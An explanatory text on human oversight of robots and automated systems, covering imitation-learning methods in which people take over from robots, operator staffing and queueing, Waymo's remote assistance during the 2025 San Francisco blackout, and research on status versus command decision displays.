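Most experiments on shared control come from research on robot learning. In imitation learning, a robot learns from an expert's demonstrations, but its small mistakes lead to situations that the demonstrations never included. A method called DAgger addresses this by collecting the expert's actions in situations the robot has reached.

DAgger can be awkward for a human expert because a weighted coin toss determines, at each moment, whether the machine carries out the expert's command or the learned controller's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that drivers experience this as a delay in the steering and may overcorrect. In their human-gated alternative, the person watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, keeps sole control until it is safe, and then hands control back. Only the corrections become new training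 data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a road with parked cars, in simulation and with a real car that drove among simulated obstacles. The driver took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. In the real-car test, the controller trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The one trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the one trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. The real-car test produced too little data for firm conclusions, and the study did not examine how drivers coped with the job.

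Kelly and colleagues also used the drivers' interventions to set a threshold for disagreement among several copies of the network. They recorded the disagreement whenever a driver took over and derived the threshold from the later values. In simulation, the controller's collision rate was about 12 times higher when it started with disagreement above the threshold than below it. They suggested using the threshold in future to switch automatically to a more conservative controller.

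Human gating uses everything the person can see, including things no sensor measures. But somebody has to watch all the time, and Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where the expert cannot recognise danger and react quickly.

### When the robot asks for help

In a robot-gated system, software decides when to call the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) does so when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the controller disagree, and it treats a situation as risky when a separate network estimates a low chance of completing the task. The risk check matters because a robot can struggle even in a familiar situation, such as when fitting a ring over a peg.

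The manager sets a budget instead of choosing the thresholds directly. With a budget of 1%, the robot calls for help when its novelty or risk score is higher than in 99% of the situations it has met before.

Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the person as

burden = number of interventions × (switching time + actions per intervention)

Suppose each switch takes as much time as ten actions. Three interventions of 15 actions then have a burden of 3 × (10 + 15) = 75, while one of 45 actions has a burden of 10 + 45 = 55, because the person does the same amount of steering but changes tasks less often. ThriftyDAgger therefore keeps the person in control for longer once an intervention has begun.

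In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots that put rings on pegs. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a robot called them. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier robot-gated methods.

| Method | Interventions | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – |
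| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with HG-DAgger, even though the participants could do something else between interventions. SafeDAgger did worst, so letting the robot ask for help doesn't improve results if it asks too often or at the wrong moments. The comparison puts HG-DAgger at a disadvantage, since its inventors tested it with one driver and one car.

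With a single robot, the advantage is less clear. After training, the ThriftyDAgger controller succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts and the HG-DAgger controller in 57. But ThriftyDAgger used more than twice as many human actions per training attempt (43.6 against 20.3), and the additional data may explain much of the difference. With human help available, both succeeded in all 20 attempts.

### ARMADA: several robots and a queue for help

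ARMADA, the system that Yu and colleagues developed, applies robot gating to real arms working in parallel. Its four tasks were pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. An intervention goes through these steps:

1. The detector compares the run so far with every expert demonstration and calculates its distance from the closest one.
2. If the distance exceeds the threshold, the robot's request joins a queue.
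3. The system assigns the earliest request to an idle operator.
4. If the robot cannot recover from its current position, the arm moves back to the latest point at which its distance score was no more than 20% of the current one. A person restores the scene to match.
5. The operator guides the robot past the difficulty, and the run continues.
6. After a round of runs, engineers retrain the controller on the original demonstrations and the new recordings.

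The rewinding in step 4 helps when, for example, the mug has fallen on its side. Without it, the operator would have to demonstrate a recovery from that position, which may be impossible even for a person.

Yu and colleagues started with 50 demonstrations per task and completed three rounds of runs, retraining the controller after the first two. ARMADA's success rate rose by an average of 25.9 percentage points, more than four times the gain from Sirius, an earlier method in which a person watches the robot constantly. The share of human intervention fell by 23.3 points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA's share had more room to fall because it started higher, as rewinding takes extra human work.

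Yu and colleagues report that the detector's balanced accuracy averaged nearly 95% over the four tasks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. Balanced accuracy was 94.5% on the marbles task and 80.2% on the mug task, so the average could be at most 93.7%, even if the detector were perfect on the other two. On the mug task, it missed about 22% of failures and raised false alarms on about 18% of successes. If nobody were watching, the failed attempts it missed would continue until the time limit.

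In another experiment, three robots folded towels at the same time in different surroundings. In 20-minute rounds, they produced more than twice as much intervention data as one robot, and the retrained controller did better in a new scene. Yu and colleagues treat a busier operator as a sign of efficient data collection, but a busier operator also has less time to recover between requests and may become overloaded.

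ARMADA removes the need for constant watching, but people still have to reset the scenes. Some failures remained after retraining because the controller could not detect how the mug was turned or how deeply the gripper held the cup. More corrections of the arm's movements are unlikely to fix these failures.

### From recommendations to direct control in data centres

Google's data-centre cooling shows why a company might stop asking people to approve each action. In 2016, Google's neural networks recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported a 40% reduction in cooling energy during a live test.

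Operators at Google's data centres had time to consider the software's cooling recommendations and the knowledge and authority to carry them out, but they found that doing so took too much effort and supervision (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Google then let the software control the cooling directly. It chose new settings every five minutes, so an operator who had to approve each one would have made 288 decisions a day.

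The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against safety constraints that the operators had defined. The local control system then checked them again against its own constraints. If the software violated a constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and control then passed gradually to conventional rules.

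Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30%. The 2016 and 2018 figures are based on different measures and baselines, so they don't show whether direct control saved more than the recommendations had. Google had also restricted the software to a narrow range of settings for safety. The better argument for direct control is that it relieved operators of work they found excessive.

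DeepMind later tested a similar system in two commercial facilities with the building-management company Trane. For three months, control alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's existing rules (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. If it found no safe action, the existing rules took over, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which describes the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

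It is unclear how Google's system works now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes recommendations that operators review and carry out, with more automation planned. This contradicts Gamble and Gao's account of direct control eight years earlier, unless Google has gone back to recommendations or uses different arrangements at different sites. The original 40% saving remains the industry's best known, although Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such savings are often hard to compare and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

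### Giving control to a person

An operator who takes over needs to know which machine has the problem, what it was trying to do, what it is doing now, what it has already tried and how much time is left. A useful message might read: "Arm 3 is holding a mug and is not moving. Two attempts to hang the mug have failed. The arm can wait until you take control." An operator who is told only that confidence is low has to find out the rest while time runs out.

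Studies of automated driving give an idea of how long it takes to hand control to a person. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took control after about 2.7 seconds on average. They took longer if they had been holding a device such as a phone.

A driver taking over from an automated car needs more time to understand the situation than to grab the wheel. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short videos of traffic, then asked them to reconstruct the final scene. People placed the other cars more accurately with longer viewing, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgement of the cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering was stable.

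These figures do not transfer directly to robots. A driver is already behind the wheel, while a remote operator may first have to open the right camera view. But a robot arm can often hold still, which a car on a motorway cannot. The studies do show that managers should not treat the time an operator takes to make a first movement as the time needed to intervene competently. If a robot cannot wait safely for half a minute, an operator who has been doing something else is a poor choice to intervene.

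It can also become unclear who has control during the handover. The operator and the controller may both try to move the arm, with the operator pushing it left while the controller steers it right. Or neither may act, because the controller stops issuing commands when the alarm goes off and the operator, seeing the arm at rest, assumes that a recovery script is about to start.

Pilots avoid confusion about who has control with a spoken exchange. The pilot giving up the controls says so, the other confirms having them, and the first confirms again. A robot and its operator can follow a similar rule, in which whoever has control keeps it until the other accepts. If the operator does not accept before a deadline, the machine switches to its fallback. The display should always show who is in control, including while a request is queued.

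### Returning control to the machine

If the same risk threshold determines both when a person takes over and when the machine resumes, control can switch back and forth. Suppose a person takes over when a risk score exceeds 0.6, and the next seven scores are 0.55, 0.62, 0.58, 0.63, 0.57, 0.40 and 0.28. With a single threshold, control changes hands six times, including the first takeover. If the machine may resume only below 0.3, control changes hands twice, at the first takeover and when the score reaches 0.28.

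The pendulum uses this principle, with thresholds of 1 and 0.1. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot calls for help when its risk is in the highest 1% but resumes only when the risk is below the median of past situations. It also compares the person's actions with those the controller would have chosen. The comparison matters because a low risk score may only mean that the person has moved the arm somewhere safe. If the controller would still steer the arm back towards the obstacle, its actions will differ from the person's.

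The result of a handover takes longer to judge on some machines. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours of data after each switch between the learned controller and the existing rules, because the effects of the previous settings could persist. A manager who judged the new controller after ten minutes could therefore mistake the old controller's effects for the new one's.

For a cobot, reasonable conditions for handing back are:

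- The risk score has stayed below the lower threshold for a set time.
- Someone has fixed the cause, or has tested the controller under the new conditions.
- The controller's proposed actions agree with the person's, or a competent person has checked them.
- The area is clear, and the arm and its load are in a position from which the controller can continue.
- The person has deliberately released control, and the machine has confirmed that it has accepted.

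A short interruption may not need all of these. A robot that has stopped because someone came too close can resume automatically when that person leaves, provided its sensors cover the whole danger area. This does not apply after an emergency stop.

### Whether the controller learns from the intervention

The manager can hand back control without using the correction as training data. An operator who pulls a robot arm away from a colleague is right to do so, but the movement doesn't demonstrate how to pack a box. Training on corrections made under abnormal conditions can also lead to a second decline like the sorting arm's.

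The timing of the takeover affects what the robot can learn. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six takeover times on a simulated drawer task in which the robot had trouble grasping an object in an unfamiliar position. After retraining with the same number of expert actions each time, the robot succeeded in 42% of attempts if the expert had taken over immediately, and in 78% if the expert had waited until step 80. With an early takeover, much of the data showed the expert opening the drawer, which the robot could already do.

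The system adjusts its threshold after each intervention. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the call came too late, so the system lowers the threshold. If the expert does what the robot would have done, the system raises it. The expert in the simulations was a program that could respond at once, so the best moment to call a human operator may be earlier.

The best time to intervene for learning may also be later than is safe. A robot about to strike someone has to stop, even if waiting would produce a more instructive correction. Near people, the threshold for intervening should therefore depend on the time left before harm, and interventions should be timed for their training value only when it is safe to wait.

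The manager can store each correction with its cause, the conditions and the name of the person who made it, then decide which ones to use for retraining. Retraining creates a different controller, so before it resumes work, engineers have to recalibrate its monitor and check that the thresholds for taking over and handing back control still hold.

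## Staffing: how many machines one operator can serve

An operator with one robot is nearly always free to take over but has little to do, so companies assign several machines to each person. A reasonable number depends on how often the machines need help, how long each request takes, and whether several machines are likely to need help at the same time.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can handle at once. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits the measure to Olsen and Goodrich (2003) and defines it as

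fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Neglect time (NT) is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to deal with the robot. If a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out (the number of such robots one operator can serve) is 10.

The interaction time has to include the time an operator needs to understand the situation. In pilot studies for *FleetScape* (2026), a display for supervising drones, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control took 38 seconds, including five to understand the situation. If every interaction took that long, one operator could serve about seven drones. The researchers then tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

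Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can control at once, varies widely across experiments, and none of the values below is a safe default for another task. In a simulated rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan its own actions and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which adding simulated search robots brought little benefit beyond about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work with eight to twelve robots per operator.

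Robots can also perform somewhat worse when one operator guides more of them. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided robots as they pushed objects in cluttered scenes. Guiding four robots in parallel cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often.

#### Why fan-out is an upper limit

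The formula assumes that the robots are identical and that each one needs help just as the operator finishes with another. In the example above, an operator with ten robots would be busy every second of the shift. Real requests sometimes overlap, and then a robot has to wait.

The times in the table apply if neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of nine minutes and one minute.

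| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |

With ten robots, a robot waits, on average, twice as long as the help takes. The operator still has some idle time, because a waiting robot makes no new requests. A two-minute wait may be fine for an arm that can hold still above a tray, but not for one that is delaying a conveyor belt. A manager should therefore base the number of machines on the longest safe wait, which will usually give a number well below the fan-out.

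### Which robot to help first

When several robots need help, someone or something has to put them in order. The ARMADA system serves the earliest request first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, rank robots by need instead. At each moment, their software assigns people as follows:

1. It gives every robot a priority score and sorts the robots by it.
2. A person who is already helping a robot stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching.
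3. After that time, the person stays if the robot still has high priority.
4. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-ranked robot that has no helper.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The best-performing method assigns human help first to robots that have stopped and need a physical reset, then to those whose controllers are uncertain, and then to those likely to need a reset soon. Early in training it ignores the stopped robots, because a controller that is still poor would soon fail again and the human's time is better spent on demonstrations.

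Hoque and colleagues judged the methods by their return on human effort:

return = (M / N) × R / (1 + H)

Here M is the number of people, N the number of robots, R the total reward for completed tasks and H the total human time. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But it caused more resets on a task in which a robot hand turned a cube, perhaps because each reset gave the hand another chance to drop the cube.

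The supervisors in the simulations were programs. When two people supervised four robot arms pushing blocks, the method still had an advantage, but only a small one. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, so the controller learns to be uncertain where it doesn't need help.

This ranking suits a warehouse, where an idle robot reduces output. It would suit vehicles poorly, because it treats a car stopped in a parking bay the same as one stopped in front of an ambulance. Hoque and colleagues also assume that people can switch between robots instantly and that the robots are independent of each other, and the second assumption failed badly in San Francisco.

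### The San Francisco blackout

The robotaxi company Waymo relies on remote assistance, in which a human agent elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice without driving it. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also present the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

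| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual volume, and answers slow down |
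| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo blocks its way. City staff call Waymo at 5:28 and 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo blocks one of their units. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 5:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

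Most crossings went well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and stopped a total of 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

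SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled in the same event, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. It also reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times.

The backlog also delayed calls on the telephone line that Waymo keeps for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. Six months earlier, during another emergency, dispatchers had called five times and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

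The 5 pm surge does not explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the way more than two hours earlier. SFMTA counted 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 blocked public transport, including one that delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because staff were too busy to write reports.

#### The hearing and the critics

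Waymo apologised at a San Francisco city hearing on 2 March 2026. Sam Cooper, who works on the company's incident response, said "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo and the city agreed that the company depended too much on firefighters and police to move its cars. But Waymo would not tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many vehicles it had per remote operator, or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

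Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune that the cause was an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having problems. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, said the event was foreseeable. "This is not an edge case," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). "California loses power all the time."

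Some experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile phone connection. Waymo's account of a backlog makes this less likely as the main cause, though an earthquake could well cause both problems. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raised the possibility that the company sorted and assigned requests badly. A poor system can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone, particularly when stopped robotaxis block each other. Operators may then have to move one car before they can free another, so treating each request separately doesn't work.

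### One cause, many requests

A large fleet normally makes staffing easier, because requests from unrelated problems even out. A blackout removes this advantage by giving hundreds of cars the same problem at once.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Waymo doesn't publish its request rates or answering times, so the following example uses invented ones.

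Suppose each vehicle makes one request per hour and an agent needs 45 seconds to answer. The requests then keep 3,000 × 45 / 3,600 = 37.5 agents busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents has a standard deviation of about six, so the staffing looks generous because all 70 agents would almost never be busy at once.

Now suppose that 300 of the vehicles enter an area without power and start asking every four minutes.

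| Vehicles | Requests per minute | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 unaffected | 45 | 33.75 |
| 300 in the blackout | 75 | 56.25 |
| All 3,000 | 120 | 90 |

The 70 agents can answer 93 requests per minute, so the backlog initially grows by about 27 per minute. Dividing the time between a vehicle's requests by the time per answer shows that each agent could serve 80 vehicles in normal conditions but only about five in the blackout. This drop would barely show in a daily average.

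The backlog's growth would slow, because a waiting car makes no new requests. If the four minutes are the time a car drives between requests, the queue levels off at about 120 cars, each waiting a little over a minute. The delay rises steeply with the number of cars affected. If 829 cars made requests at the same rate, each would wait nearly nine minutes, and with a single queue, cars in other cities would wait as long. Preventing the backlog by staffing alone would take about 183 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

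The example also raises a question about Waymo's explanation. Spread over 11 hours, 7,000 crossings come to about 11 per minute. Even if every crossing had required a confirmation, 70 agents taking 45 seconds each could have handled several times as many. So the requests must have been heavily concentrated in time, or cars sent repeated requests, or each answer took much longer, or far fewer agents were available. These causes have different remedies, and outsiders can't tell which applied without knowing how many requests there were and how long each one took.

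Factories face the same risk on a smaller scale. One worker might easily serve a dozen sorting arms that each need help a few times an hour. But if the arms share lamps that fail, all twelve may need help with every object.

### What the companies disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how they use remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to reveal how often their vehicles receive help. Without that number, outsiders cannot check the companies' staffing.

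Their reasons differed. May Mobility called the figure confidential and said that comparisons between companies could mislead because nobody has standardised the measure. Nuro cited security, privacy and trade secrets. Aurora (2026) wrote only that the frequency "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages describe the mix of requests, so the total could have gone up or down.

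In the report, Waymo is the only one of the seven with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Only its Event Response Team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). This team could therefore become a bottleneck in a local emergency, even if other agents were free.

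Working hours differ too. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's agents take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, so they actively work 6 hours and 55 minutes of an 8-hour, 15-minute day. A company on that schedule would need about 84 people on shift to keep 70 at their desks.

Markey asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it, but the companies that gave numbers mostly reported latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent. The averages ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, with 150 for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, while Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. A delay of a quarter of a second matters if someone is steering remotely, as Tesla's operators can at up to 10 miles per hour. However, latency does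 not include the time a car waits in a queue, which was the problem in San Francisco.

All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The report casts doubt on this, citing a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information. Several companies also said that a vehicle stops safely if nobody answers, but the stopped vehicle can still block the street even if its passengers are safe.

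Senator Markey asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and announced a bill that would cover agents' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Of these provisions, reporting would do the most to prevent another backlog, as long as it includes request rates and waiting times during the busiest minutes as well as averages.

### Remedies and their costs

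The cheapest remedy is to have the cars send fewer requests. Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to its product manager Chinmay Jain (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). If each of the 300 cars in the example sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every four, the fleet would need 45 agents instead of 90. But the cars would lose a human check when conditions are least normal. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. Whether it can now do without them depends on how often an agent's answer stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo could find out from its own records.

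When many cars need help for the same reason, agents can also respond once instead of answering each car separately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* notes that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time per robot and so raises fan-out. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and staff can mark the affected region on a map. But one wrong decision then affects every car in the region. A shared answer also covers only what the cars have in common, such as the lights being out. Each car still has to determine whether a pedestrian is crossing or a police officer is directing traffic.

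Priority rules help when there are still too many requests. A car that is blocking an ambulance should come before one that is delaying only its passenger, and a car at the front of a jam before those stuck behind it. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system but did not publish the rules. Triage adds no capacity, so other cars wait longer, and the software has to identify what each car is obstructing. Keeping a few agents free for the emergency services also makes other cars wait longer. Reserving five of the 70 would reduce the number of requests the others can answer from 93 to 87 per minute, which seems a small loss for being able to answer a fire dispatcher at once.

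Every delay is less serious if the car waits somewhere harmless. Smith has long argued that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state needs a minimum standard, and that a vehicle that just pauses in a traffic lane perhaps should not count as fully driverless. Aurora says its trucks would pull off the motorway if nobody answered. In a city, the car may have to keep driving while it is unsure, and in a traffic jam there may be no free kerb to stop at. Waiting also uses energy. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026.

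The last resort is to suspend the service before the queue becomes unmanageable. This loses revenue and strands people who may need a ride in an emergency. It also takes effect slowly, because the cars have to drive back through the same dark junctions. On 20 December, the city received most of its reports after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Managers should therefore suspend the service while agents still have spare capacity. In the example, a manager might start to park cars when requests reach 75 per minute, instead of waiting until they pass 93.

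Waymo acted earlier when a storm hit the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. It followed the forecast, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A smaller fleet limits how many cars can get stuck at once, but those still on the road need a safe place to stop and someone who can move them.

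## Presenting the recommended action

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without a crash.

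This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States, and its findings on this case are still preliminary. It has established that the weather was clear, it was daylight, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the Waymo moved off. Four other vehicles passed the bus while the Waymo was stopped, and a fifth followed the Waymo past the bus.

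The NTSB has not yet reported whether the agent saw live video or a still picture, or whether the stop arms were clearly visible. The reason for the agent's answer is also unknown. A still picture could have been taken between flashes of the lights, or the agent could have inferred from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading, but these are guesses. Without the agent's screen and the exact timing, nobody can tell whether a better display would have prevented the mistake.

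The published question is ambiguous. "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent cannot see them. The question is also about the state of the bus, but the answer determines what the car does next. The NTSB does not report whether the screen displayed a warning that "No" would send the car past the bus. It would be safer to ask only whether the red lights are flashing or a stop arm is out, offer "can't tell" as an answer, and state what the car will do after each reply.

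### Showing the state or naming an action

When a lamp fails over a sorting line, a screen can show a measurement (the pictures are darker than an hour ago), an interpretation (a lamp has probably failed), or a recommended action (the worker should take over). Researchers call a screen that stops at the interpretation a status display, and one that names the action a command display.

Aircraft icing is a good test of status and command displays because ice on the wings and ice on the tail need nearly opposite responses. Pilots respond to a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and to a tail stall by pulling back on the controls and raising the flaps. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, had 27 commercial pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and four with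 no ice. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports that pilots stalled in 30% of approaches without an aid, 18% with accurate information from one and 89% with inaccurate information. The information was right 70% of the time. If these stall rates apply evenly across the approaches, pilots with an aid stalled in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89), more often than pilots without one. The information would have to be right about 83% of the time for the two groups to stall equally often.

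The published stall rates combine the status and command displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm when pilots used the command display and when icing conditions were unfamiliar. One plausible reason for the difference between displays is that pilots with a status display had to work out the response themselves, which gave them a chance to notice that the diagnosis did not fit the aircraft's behavior.

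Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, suggest a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, and a status display when a wrong action would be very serious or there is more time. This less sweeping rule is more useful, since no aid is perfect, but it is unclear for problems that are both urgent and dangerous. With a robot, it is often best to stop the arm automatically first, so that the person has time to read a status display.

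Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, tested whether the form of the command matters. Eighteen people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid gave them only information about the units. The other three supported the decision itself by showing all the possible pairings, the best three or only the best one. The aids were right 80% of the time in some sessions and 60% in others.

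Reliable support made people faster. At 80% reliability, wrong advice from any of the three decision aids reduced accuracy more than wrong information from the information aid. At 60%, both kinds of error were harmful. Greater reliability can therefore make the remaining errors more harmful, perhaps because people check less. Pilots might also trust a more reliable aid more, so the 83% break-even figure for icing is probably too low.

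Bad information can affect professionals too. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that air traffic controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation, but did significantly worse when it was imperfect. A conflict detector describes a situation without choosing a response, so status displays can also mislead people.

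A later meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), supports the distinction between status and command. More automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely where automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. The finding is a strong argument for always showing the state, even on a screen that also recommends an action.

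### One action or several

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots used a computer to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten could only sketch routes, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask it for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and also received a suggested route as soon as each case began.

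In the third of four cases, the suggestion was deliberately poor. For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch routes chose this one, compared with three who could request a route and four who received the suggestion automatically. With only ten pilots per group, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

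Nine of the ten pilots who received the suggestion explored more than one general direction in detail, so the mistake did not come from accepting it blindly. Several pilots instead treated the suggestion as the default. They looked at a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the eastern one without examining its storms as closely. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

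But withholding suggestions also had drawbacks. In another case, four of the ten pilots without suggestions flew south around a storm, which took about 3% more fuel and eight more minutes than the northern route. Three of the pilots in that group had not looked at the winds. Only one of the 20 pilots with computer-generated routes did not go north. In the San Antonio case, one pilot without suggestions chose a route that used 24% more fuel than the sensible western one.

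Layton and colleagues therefore suggest that the computer show the best route of each general kind, such as one north and one south of a storm. The pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. The experiment did not test this design, and they warn that people may fixate on the options displayed and miss a better one.

GridOptions, a tool for power-grid operators, works on a similar principle. It searches for solutions that are good but different from each other, and presents evidence for and against each. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. They argue that it reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance by drawing on the operators' expertise, but they give no measurements of either.

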